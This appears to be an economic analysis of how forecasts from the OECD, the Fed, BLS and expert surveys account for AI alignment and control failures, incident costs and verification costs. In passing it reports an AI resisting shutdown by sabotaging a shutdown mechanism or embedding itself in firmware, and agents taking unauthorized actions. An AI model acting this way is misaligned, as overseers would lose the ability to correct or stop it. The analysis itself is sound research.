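Feng doesn't report how likely these events are or how the losses were estimated. Without the method, readers can't tell whether a loss of $85 billion consists of stopped production, equipment that needed replacing, stolen money, or some mixture. Only stopped production directly lowers GDP.

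### How large the losses are

US GDP is roughly $31 trillion a year, so the OECD's range of costs per event equals about 0.04% to 0.27% of annual GDP, or about three hours to one day of national output.

These incidents would do limited damage on a national scale. An $85 billion event every five years would cost an average of $17 billion a year, or 0.05% of GDP. Even the low end of the OECD's productivity range, 0.2 percentage points, would be worth about $60 billion to the United States in the first year, and more each year after as the gains accumulated. Incidents of this size would have to be very frequent to cancel out the benefits of AI.

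The worst event in the OECD's range also costs about a nineteenth of the loss in Bloomberg's market simulation. The simulation covers a shock to the whole world economy, while the OECD's range covers one event in one country, and neither includes an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI failures are a smaller danger than a crash in AI shares.

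Other attempts to cost AI failures give some idea of how much the estimates depend on the choice of event. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of published scenarios from past disasters of similar size. In one scenario, by Kalra and Boudreaux, organisations quickly adopt an AI security system because it works. It begins to revoke administrators' access and tighten restrictions until hospitals, ports and other infrastructure barely function. People try to take it offline, but it has embedded itself in firmware and backups. The *Playbook* compares this to a severe hurricane, with Hurricane Sandy as the lower bound and Hurricane Maria as the upper. For another scenario, it averages two estimates of the cost of Covid-19.

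The hurricane comparison is a reasonable way to estimate the cost of a few weeks of disruption, but it assumes that people regain control of the system fairly soon, which is in doubt. A hurricane ends, and rebuilding can start while people still control their computers. In the scenario, the system resists removal and the United States ends up seeking foreign aid. The same caution applies to any loss estimate based on a disaster with a known end.

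### How an incident could spread

AI incidents may cause economic harm beyond their direct losses. The OECD cites evidence from banking that cyber incidents can lead depositors to withdraw money and banks to lend less. A firm that has never been attacked may then be unable to borrow and so postpone hiring or investment. Economists call this a credit supply channel. The OECD says it is not yet clear whether AI incidents would have the same effect.

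Insurance could add to the damage from an AI catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes insurers responding by excluding AI from their policies. Companies would then refuse to deploy systems they could not insure, and adoption might freeze or reverse.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a precedent. They cost an estimated $150 billion in today's money in direct losses and lost output, mostly because of consumer fear. Insurers made things worse by withdrawing cover that borrowers needed for bank loans, which grounded commercial flights and halted large construction projects. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that if AI catastrophes resemble the worst cyber scenarios, the output at risk in North America and Europe over five years could reach trillions of dollars.

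That is far above the OECD's $85 billion, but the two figures cover different things. The OECD's figure is a loss from a single event. The larger figure is a conjecture about a catastrophe and its aftermath across two continents over five years, and it is based on a comparison with cyberattacks that the text makes only conditionally.

Several organisations might also fail together. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. In an August 2026 letter to finance ministers and central bank governors, he called cyber risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, Martin reports. He urged financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once or strikes technology they share.

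If the losses simply added up, ten events of $85 billion each would cost $850 billion, or 2.7% of US GDP and about 0.7% of world output. The true figure could be lower if the same repair fixed all ten, or much higher if customers lost confidence in sound banks.

A run of incidents might set off the market correction that the OECD simulates separately. According to an AI-generated news summary, 金融界's *经合组织警告* (2026), the OECD also expects that growing cyber threats could slow the development and use of AI and hold down earnings growth. Disappointing earnings are one of the triggers for a fall in AI valuations. If the two risks are connected in this way, a forecaster who estimates each alone and adds them up could miss the most damaging case, in which investors lower their expectations of AI earnings after a security failure.

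### Jobs, finance and control at the Federal Reserve

*What will AI mean for the labour market?*, a reprint of Barr's speech, presents his three scenarios in full. None of them involves losing control of AI.

In the gradual scenario, productivity grows at least about as fast as it did in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some occupations disappear, others emerge, and most workers have time to retrain. Barr finds the evidence so far most consistent with this scenario and expects disruption to the labour market to be painful but relatively short. He gives no probabilities. He cites a study estimating that AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, but notes that other studies find much smaller or larger effects.

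The "jobless boom" is the worst case for workers, and it happens because AI fulfils its promise. AI agents take over professional and service jobs, robots and autonomous vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport, and layoffs soar. Labour force participation falls over time because a large share of people become "essentially unemployable". Society then has to rethink its safety net so that the gains do not all go to the owners of capital and a few industry stars.

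In the third scenario AI stalls, perhaps for lack of training data, electricity or capital. The OECD and the IMF worry about the same disappointment. Barr says the main risks in this scenario move from the labour market to the financial sector, so his worst cases concern jobs and finance. He recalls the overbuilding of American railways in the nineteenth century and of fibre-optic networks in the early 2000s.

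Elsewhere in the speech, Barr says agents can pursue general goals "with limited human supervision", and gives this as a reason to expect them to take on more kinds of work. He also says Fed staff use AI "within clear guardrails" to update old software. But supervision does not vary between his scenarios for the wider economy. If effective guardrails turned out to be expensive or unreliable, firms might adopt AI more slowly than in the first scenario, or adopt it quickly and have more incidents.

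The Fed staff work that Warsh described goes further than Barr's speech and reportedly includes attacks on critical infrastructure.

To set interest rates, central bankers mostly need to know how AI changes productivity and investment. Barr explains that a lasting productivity boom would raise r*, the interest rate that keeps a healthy economy in balance, because firms would want to borrow more and households, expecting higher wages, might save less. Barr had already modestly raised a personal estimate of r* because productivity was growing faster. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has a box on AI, long-term growth and r* in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*.

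An estimate of r* that assumes AI goes well can be wrong without doing much harm, because a central bank can change its rate at the next meeting. A government that used the same assumption to decide how to regulate AI would find its mistake harder to reverse.

### How each institution treats failure

Official scenarios often vary the speed of AI progress. In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), the OECD considers it plausible that progress will stall, slow down, continue or accelerate by 2030. These paths differ only in speed, so a forecaster who wanted to include failures of alignment or control would have to split each path into cases where they succeed and cases where they fail, probably with different probabilities for each path.

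The table applies the test of number, exclusion or silence to the official work on AI described above.

| Work | Gain from AI | Risks considered | Treatment of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, December 2026 outlook | Investment now; 0.2 to 0.6 points a year on productivity growth if use widens | Market fall with high energy prices; severe AI incidents | A loss of $11 billion to $85 billion per US event, with no probability reported |
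| OECD, trajectories to 2030 | Depends on the speed of progress | Progress stalls or slows | Not mentioned in the abstract |
| Barr's scenarios | 0.3 to 0.9 points a year on TFP growth, from a cited study | Mass unemployment; an investment bust | Not mentioned in the scenarios |
| Fed staff contingencies | No figure reported | Job losses; a fall in share prices; attacks on infrastructure | Misuse named, with no number reported |

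The IMF's warning about profits does not show how it treats failures of alignment or control, since it could be worried about both a bubble and security. The Financial Stability Board identifies the danger of such failures but does not forecast growth.

The OECD's December outlook falls between the categories because it estimates a loss, which most forecasts do not, but reports no probability. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) explain why a probability is hard to estimate. There is little historical evidence, AI systems change quickly, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict what they do in use. An analyst may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks an economy will suffer.

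They recommend that governments reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the ability to adapt. A regulator can do all of that without knowing p. A bank supervisor, for instance, can require lenders to keep working when a shared AI provider goes down, whether that happens once a year or once in a generation. But an unconditional growth forecast needs an estimate of how often such outages will happen.

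## Employment projections and the cost of supervising AI

Forecasters who project employment need to know how much human work remains after AI takes over part of a task. Some of that work is supervision, which includes checking results, answering for mistakes and switching systems off when something goes wrong. If AI needs more supervision, more jobs survive and output grows less. Alignment and control therefore affect job projections even if no catastrophe occurs.

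### From exposed tasks to jobs

Researchers usually project AI's effect on jobs by first scoring each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up. They then assume a rate of adoption, subtract the work that AI displaces and add new work. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, AI could take over 40% of their hours, and half of employers adopt it. That displaces 20,000 jobs. If lower prices attract enough customers to support 8,000 new jobs, the occupation ends up with 88,000.

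Estimates of the adoption rate vary widely. Barr cites a Census Bureau survey in which 17% of US businesses reported using AI in December 2025, and a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms in which 88% did. At 17% adoption, AI would displace 6,800 jobs in the example instead of 20,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) introduced its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* in August 2026. They combine five outside studies to sort occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. Three of the studies estimate what AI could do in theory, and two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. BLS ranks every occupation within each study, takes the median rank for each of the two kinds of study, and groups occupations with similar results.

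The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that a category is not a forecast of job losses, adoption or productivity. The theoretical studies also assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, so they are badly out of date.

As BLS describes them, none of the five studies scores whether an employer could check the AI's work or who would be liable for it. Microsoft's comes closest, because it accounts for how often the AI succeeds. All five also treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks. That assumption suits checking poorly, because people usually learn to spot errors in a kind of work by doing it.

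### The Bureau of Labor Statistics projections

In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that US employment will grow by 3.5%, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. BLS expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 4.0%, or 752,100, partly because of AI, and computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3%. It also expects AI to create work in data centres and electricity supply.

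The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses exposure scores only to help its staff choose which occupations to research, according to slides on its method. The staff then study how AI might change each occupation and adjust the projections conservatively. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) gives an earlier example of such an adjustment. As digital cameras spread, BLS projected that jobs for photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. They fell by about two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800. BLS was right that jobs would decline, but even with good evidence of a structural change, it predicted only about a third of the drop.

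Much of the result also follows from the assumptions. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Methods Overview*, the agency starts from the future labour force, projects total output and demand, divides output among industries, and works out how many workers each industry needs and in which occupations. The underlying economic model is designed to reach full employment in the target year. BLS explains that any unemployment left in that year is frictional, meaning that people are between jobs, not out of work because demand is too weak. Mass unemployment from AI therefore cannot appear in the 2035 total, whatever AI does. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, by contrast, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030.

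The Bureau of Labor Statistics also explicitly assumes that no major new wars or natural disasters, including pandemics, will occur, that existing laws will stay in force, and that technology will advance at its past pace. The agency calls the result a projection, meaning a plausible path under these assumptions, rather than a forecast, which would try to predict what will happen. It acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that recent AI developments could make technology advance faster than before.

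A forecast can put a number on failure, explicitly exclude it or not mention it, and the BLS projections fall between the last two. BLS explicitly excludes some possible consequences of failure, since an engineered pandemic would violate its assumption about pandemics even though it isn't a natural disaster. But it does not name AI accidents, misuse or loss of control as causes. Its assumption about laws also rules out a new ban on AI in some line of work, which is a likely response to a serious accident.

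### What checking costs

Before employers hand over a task that AI can do, they usually also need someone who can tell whether the result is right, someone to bear the liability if it is wrong, and a way to stop the system. BLS already allows for these conditions in some occupations. In the 2010s, it did not adjust its projections for truck drivers, despite predictions that autonomous vehicles would replace them. Machovec and colleagues explain that BLS expected regulatory and public safety concerns to slow adoption. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

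AI can draft a legal brief quickly, but a lawyer still has to review it for errors, bias and invented material. In its 2023–33 projections, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast employment growth of 5.2% for lawyers and 1.2% for paralegals and legal assistants. It expected AI's productivity gains to affect the latter group most.

Checking AI's work can reduce or eliminate the saving from using it. Suppose a task takes people 100 hours, and AI cuts this to 40, saving 60% of the labour cost before any checking. If checking costs 10%, 30% or 60% of the original labour bill, the saving falls to 50%, 30% or zero. This assumes that checkers earn the same as the people who did the task before, and leaves out the cost of running the AI.

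| Cost of checking | Net saving | Hours of ordinary work | Hours of checking | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 30% | 30% | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 60% | 0% | 40 | 60 | 100 |

In the last case an employer gains nothing from AI and would probably keep doing the task the old way. (If checking took back 10%, 30% or 60% of the saving, and not of the original bill, the net savings would be 54%, 42% and 24%, and 46, 58 or 76 human hours would remain.)

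The number of human hours also depends on who does the checking. If checkers earn twice as much, the same money buys half as many hours of checking, so a 30% checking cost leaves 55 human hours instead of 70. The employer saves the same amount but employs fewer people.

Higher demand could make up for the lost hours. At 50 hours per task, employers would need twice as many tasks to keep everyone employed, and at 70 hours they would need 43% more. Machovec and colleagues make a similar argument about software developers. BLS projected that the number of developers would grow by 17.9% between 2023 and 2033 because cheaper software should increase demand for it.

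Checking costs also affect productivity forecasts. Acemoglu estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of affected tasks by the average saving, so a checking cost that halves the saving also halves the gain. Korinek and colleagues assign each task instance to people or capital, whichever is cheaper, with no separate charge for checking. Their productivity gains may already allow for routine corrections, but an extra charge for legal review or safety monitoring would return some work to people, lowering both output and unemployment in their extreme scenario.

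### Why firms might check too little

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a whole model around this cost. They argue that as AI gets cheaper, growth depends less on how much AI can do than on how much of its work people can check. For each task,

cost to automate = i ÷ K

cost to verify = w × t ÷ S.

Here i measures how hard the task is to automate, K is the scale of computing power and reusable knowledge, w is the wage of the expert who checks, t is how long an error takes to show, and S is the stock of human experience. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to show. Experienced experts can often anticipate such errors, so S lowers the cost.

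Firms automate a task if doing so costs less than the wage, and they can afford to check the work if verification costs less than their budget for it. This sorts tasks into four groups. AI can safely do tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to check. People keep doing tasks that are affordable to check but still too expensive to automate. A third group is neither cheap to automate nor affordable to check. The dangerous group, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", contains tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

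They expect this group to grow. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, but checking depends on experience, which people build up by doing ordinary work. In their model,

long-run experience = (hours of ordinary work + hours of simulated practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades.

If AI halves the amount of ordinary work and nobody adds simulated practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of checking AI's work doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Experts face a related problem, because their corrections become training data for the systems that may replace them.

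There is some evidence that AI is reducing junior employment. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, mostly where AI replaced work rather than assisted workers. But Barr reports that in a New York Fed survey, many more AI-using firms planned to retrain staff than to lay them off. Fewer junior jobs now could mean fewer people competent to check AI's work in ten years, but the study of young workers did not measure anyone's ability to do so.

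The model's main conclusion is that firms have an incentive to deploy AI without adequate checks, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. In the earlier example, where the original labour bill is 100 and checking costs 30, a firm that checks saves 30. If it doesn't check, it saves 60 but causes an expected loss of 50, of which it bears 10 and its customers and the public bear 40.

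| | Gain to the firm | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI with checking | 30 | 30 |
| AI without checking | 50 | 10 |

The firm does better by skipping the checks, even though society as a whole does worse. If the firm were liable for the full loss, it would gain only 10 without checking, so it would have good reason to check. This is roughly why Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability and insurance, along with better monitoring tools and simulated practice for junior staff.

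In their model, harm from poorly aligned AI is

harm = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share of AI work that people can check) × amount of AI work,

with alignment measured from 0 to 1. At an alignment of 0.9, with people able to check 70% of the work, 3% of AI work does harm. That work uses real resources and may count towards output while failing to do what anyone wanted. Catalini and colleagues fear a "Hollow Economy" in which measured activity soars and people get much less from it.

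Alignment also changes in the model, falling when AI can do more than people can check and rising when people spend more time on oversight. The equation for this measures the danger as the share of tasks AI can do minus the share people can afford to check, even if these are different tasks. Suppose AI can do 40% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, but only 20% are in both groups. The difference is negative, so the equation predicts no decline in alignment, even though people can't afford to check half of the tasks AI can do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the unchecked tasks are what matter, but keep the simpler measure because they expect automation to outpace checking.

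The model's equations aren't estimated from data, so it gives a mechanism but not the size of its effect. It also counts only checked AI work as productive, which seems too pessimistic, since a correct invoice is just as useful if nobody checked it.

If AI can check the work of other AI, the cost of verification may fall almost as fast as the cost of automation. Catalini and colleagues think such checks give false confidence, because a system and its AI checker may share the same blind spots. That seems most worrying for work with no outside test of success, and less so for a program that has to pass a fixed set of tests, though the tests can also be incomplete.

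Finding a problem helps only if someone can then stop the system. In older tests that Catalini and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the mechanism in 7 of 100. They attribute this mainly to training that rewarded finishing the task.

### How weak control can save jobs or destroy them

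Two forecasters could agree that AI systems are hard to control and still disagree about jobs, because they expect employers to respond differently.

In the first forecast, employers notice that AI is poorly controlled, so they adopt it slowly, as with autonomous trucks, or hire people to supervise it. An insurer with 100 claims handlers might then keep 70, including 30 who check the AI. If checking is expensive enough, it keeps all 100. Weak control protects jobs in this forecast but reduces output.

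The second is that employers will skip the checks. The insurer cuts its staff to 40, and for two years its figures look excellent. Then it discovers that the AI has been wrongly rejecting claims. It has to compensate customers, and regulators ban the system. Without the AI, the insurer again needs about 100 handlers, but it may go bankrupt before it can hire them, and some of the people it let go will have moved on. Experienced replacements will be scarce if it stopped training juniors.

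BLS projects that employment in computing infrastructure and data processing will grow by 25.1%, or 120,400 jobs, by 2035, and it expects data centres to support jobs in electricity generation. Because these industries supply AI, many of those jobs would also disappear if a serious accident led governments to ban the building of AI systems. The total might still be small next to the 752,100 office jobs that BLS expects to disappear. Employers would keep some of those office jobs if they could no longer use AI.

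A job forecast that assumes alignment and control succeed can be wrong in either direction if they don't, whereas an output forecast will usually be too optimistic. The job forecast may predict too many losses if supervision turns out to need many people, or too few if unsafe deployment bankrupts companies. Extra supervision keeps people employed from the start, but job losses from skipped checks may come years later, so a two-year projection could miss them entirely.

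### The price of precaution

AI companies' spending on control also gives some idea of its cost. In August, Heath (2026) reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored systems. That is a substantial cost for a company that runs AI on a huge scale, but it is probably small compared with the cost of human review. If an AI system uses $5 of computing power on a task, monitoring at this rate costs $1, while half an hour of an expert's time at $60 an hour costs $30. The saving is only worthwhile if automated monitoring catches the errors that the expert would.

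Precautions also take staff time. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. The engineers still counted as employed and productive while they worked on safety instead of new products.

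In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as the sequel to a September essay that called for slower AI development. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

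Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with a model of how AI research speeds up further progress, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They explain that the delays are short because researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

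These estimates concern AI capabilities, but they can be converted into a rough economic cost. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI adds about 3 percentage points to US growth in the year to 2030. If a safety delay moved that whole path back by six weeks, GDP would be about 0.35% lower that year, or a little over $100 billion in today's economy. That figure is probably too high for a pause at one company, since customers can use its competitors' models.

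A forecaster should weigh these costs against any reduction in the failure probability p. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and so is not fixed. If so, a forecast that subtracts the cost of a delay but leaves p unchanged makes every precaution look like a waste.

There is no agreement on how much precaution is enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, because the US lead over China is too short. A delay that long would cost far more than one of six weeks. By the same arithmetic, a two-year delay would leave GDP about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been.

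## Expert surveys, medians and the chance of catastrophe

The builders of an economic model decide which outcomes it can produce, whereas survey respondents who expect a catastrophe can include it in their forecasts. At least a few respondents did so in the most detailed survey of AI's effects on the US economy. Their answers hardly affect the survey's headline figures, because those figures are medians.

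### Growth and participation in the survey

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and most come from a US government forecasting tournament. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

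Respondents divided 100% among three descriptions of what AI can do at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people. Under rapid progress, no freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent can outperform it, and it can compress years of research into months or days.

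They then forecast the economy unconditionally, given everything they believed, and again under each scenario. For growth and participation, they gave a median, a 10th percentile (a value they thought the outcome had a one-in-ten chance of falling below) and a 90th percentile in the unconditional and rapid cases. The table gives the median answer in each group.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
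|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Average probability of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Yearly growth 2045–49, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly growth 2045–49, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 10th to 90th percentile, rapid progress | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |
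| Participation rate 2050, unconditional | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation rate 2050, rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The economists also expect 2.5% growth for 2025–29. That is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts Karger and colleagues compare it with, most of which are close to 2%, but barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. Economists said that new technologies spread slowly, and that an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips would hold growth back.

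Labour force participation was 62.6% in January 2025. The economists expect it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 under slow progress and to 55.0% under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute the gap of 4.2 points to AI. Among about 270 million adults, that gap amounts to 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs. The CBO expects participation to stay around 62%.

The 3.5% growth forecast is less certain than it looks. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American economists. Without the weights, forecast growth under rapid progress would be 4.0% instead of 3.5%, and participation 58% instead of 55%. A separate panel answered a shorter version in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress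 a 20% chance, twice the main survey's figure, but forecast similar growth.

### Where the economists disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's effect on the economy mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by fitting a probability curve to each respondent's percentiles, pooling the curves and splitting the variance of the pooled curve into four parts.

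| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth 2045–49 | Participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario happens | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario happens | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists who agree about how fast AI will progress still disagree a lot about how it will affect growth and jobs. Differing views on the speed of progress account for almost none of this disagreement, so Karger and colleagues conclude that the dispute is mostly about economics.

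Part of this has a simpler explanation in the 2050 forecasts. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, and one economist wrote that all three would reach the same capabilities by 2050, just at different dates. If many respondents agreed, the scenario would matter little to their 2050 forecasts even if they gave AI's capabilities great weight.

The split also doesn't separate disagreements about economics from disagreements about safety. Two economists may both assume rapid progress, but one expects people to stay in control of AI and the other expects them to lose it. Their growth forecasts will differ, and the split will count the difference as disagreement within a scenario, alongside disputes over retraining and power stations. Some of the 19.4% could therefore be disagreement about alignment and control.

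The economists' pooled forecast can't include much chance of catastrophe, because the analysis trimmed extreme outcomes. The forecast's standard deviation for 2045–49 is only 2.2 percentage points. A 1% chance that output disappears altogether would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 10 points.

### How respondents could enter a catastrophe

The questions included no instruction to assume that AI goes well. For GDP growth, respondents were to enter −100% and explain why if they expected that, at a given percentile, the question would no longer make sense, "for example, if human economic activity ceases". The other questions had equivalent instructions. Respondents were to enter 0% for participation if, for instance, the adult population was zero, and 0% for the share of wealth held by the richest tenth if humans went extinct.

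This treats failure more openly than most forecasts do, because respondents could give it a number. (The same clause appears in a March 2026 question about inflation, so it may be standard wording and not a sign of special concern about AI.) But percentiles record that number very coarsely. A respondent who thinks extinction has a 5% chance has no reason to enter −100% anywhere, because even the 10th percentile falls among the futures in which people survive. Two respondents who put the chance at 15% and 45% both enter −100% at the 10th percentile and an ordinary growth rate at the median.

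A forecast of zero labor force participation is also ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody needs a job or that nobody is alive. One superforecaster gave a median of 0% for 2050 on the grounds that AI would have displaced people from work.

Recoverable catastrophes are even harder to detect in the answers. The long-term growth question covers only 2045–49. If a pandemic killed millions and wrecked the economy in 2038, rebuilding could make growth from 2045 unusually fast, and a respondent who foresaw this would correctly enter a high number. Karger and colleagues also project the size of the economy in 2050, at $43.7 trillion unconditionally and $54.7 trillion under rapid progress. They had growth forecasts only for 2025–29 and 2045–49, so they drew a straight line between the two rates, and a disaster in the fifteen years between those periods would not show up in the projection.

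Before the analysis, Karger and colleagues wrote to experts whose answers looked like mistakes. They queried median growth forecasts below −2% or above 30%, and forecasts in which faster AI progress moved an outcome in the opposite direction from the one more than 85% of respondents predicted. Someone who thought that AI would probably end the economy would have been contacted. But they told the experts that nobody had to change a forecast they believed in, and neither check led to any exclusions, so the checks probably removed few sincere predictions of catastrophe.

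### What respondents wrote about catastrophe

Karger and colleagues print nine of the explanations that respondents gave for their growth forecasts. They grouped respondents by whether their forecasts for 2030 were high, middling or low, used a language model to score the explanations for quality, and took the top three from each group. All three from the high group discuss catastrophe, though nine examples can't show how common any view was.

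One superforecaster put the chance that people will develop AGI by 2050 at over 50%, and the chance of human extinction if they develop it at 40%. Together these imply a more than 20% chance that people develop AGI by 2050 and it leads to extinction, though perhaps after that date. The superforecaster set the 10th percentiles at −100%, as instructed, and gave a median forecast for growth to 2030 of 3.84%, well above the typical 2.5%.

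One economist saw at least a 10% risk of a catastrophic outcome by 2050 and entered −100% growth at the 10th percentile, adding that this figure might belong at the 15th or 20th. At the high end, the same economist entered 20% growth for a material utopia. The median forecast to 2030 was 3.5%.

Another economist, who forecast 4% growth, left out wars, pandemics and severe climate disasters because they considered them unlikely before 2030, even though the survey counts the forecast as unconditional. For the longer term, the same economist feared that under rapid progress humanity could lose control of AI, or someone could misuse it to make a bioweapon, which might destroy most of civilisation and so reduce growth to zero. But zero growth means that output stays the same. Under the survey's instructions, an end to economic activity should be entered as −100%.

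A superforecaster in the middle group wrote that AI could run out of control under moderate progress, but assumed no catastrophes or setbacks under rapid progress and forecast growth of 10.4%. That forecast is conditional on success. The survey's medians therefore combine forecasts that account for possible failure with forecasts that assume it won't happen, and the published figures don't show how many there were of each.

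Across all the explanations, people who forecast high growth mentioned the extreme risks of rapid progress more often than people who forecast low growth. This makes sense if high forecasts and fear of these risks both come from expecting AI to become very powerful. But it also means respondents who worry about catastrophe may be raising the survey's median growth forecast.

The worry is a minor theme in the write-ups. The abstract does not mention it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study for general readers, lists existential risk alongside war and social collapse in the last of four reasons why economists expect modest growth. The same list includes ordinary constraints such as the time it takes to build a power plant.

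### Why a median hardly moves

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, lined up from the lowest growth to the highest. If ten of them end in catastrophe, those ten take the lowest places. The median is the 50th place in the line, which is now the 40th of the 90 successful futures, or roughly their 44th percentile. In general, if the failure probability p is below 0.5 and every failure ranks below every success,

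median of all futures = the (0.5 − p) ÷ (1 − p) quantile of the successful futures.

With p at 10%, this is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44. Catastrophic futures shift the median a few places along the line, however bad they are. Ten futures with growth of −1% would shift it as much as ten in which everyone dies.

The economists' forecast for 2045–49 under rapid progress, with a median of 3.5% and a 10th percentile of 1.0%, illustrates the size of the shift. The table assumes that these figures describe only the successful futures and that outcomes below the median follow a normal curve. It shows how the forecast changes as the failure probability rises. The average in the last column counts every catastrophe as −100% and every success as 3.5%.

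| Failure probability | Median falls at this percentile of successful futures | Median growth | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50th | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 47th | 3.4% | −1.7% |
| 10% | 44th | 3.2% | −6.9% |
| 20% | 38th | 2.9% | −17.2% |
| 40% | 17th | 1.6% | −37.9% |
| Over 50% | None | −100% | Below −48% |

A forecaster who thought there was a 40% chance of losing everything would report median growth of 1.6%. Without an explanation, readers would assume that number reflected a view about ageing or slow adoption. The risk becomes apparent from the median only once it passes 50%, when the median drops abruptly from a low growth rate to −100%.

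The 10th percentile is more sensitive than the median to a small chance of extinction. But by the same reasoning, it falls only from 1.0% to about 0.3% when p is 5%, and it reaches −100% only when p exceeds 10%. The economists' range of 1.0% to 7.0% under rapid progress is therefore compatible with a substantial chance of extinction.

These figures come from one forecaster's beliefs. Karger and colleagues then take the median across respondents, separately for each percentile, which can remove any remaining sign of catastrophe. In a group of 100 economists who all expect 3.5% growth if AI goes well, sixty might rule out catastrophe and forty might give it a 30% chance. The forty would report medians of about 2.4% and 10th percentiles of −100%. The group's median forecast would still be 3.5% and its 10th percentile 1.0%, even though its average estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be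 12%.

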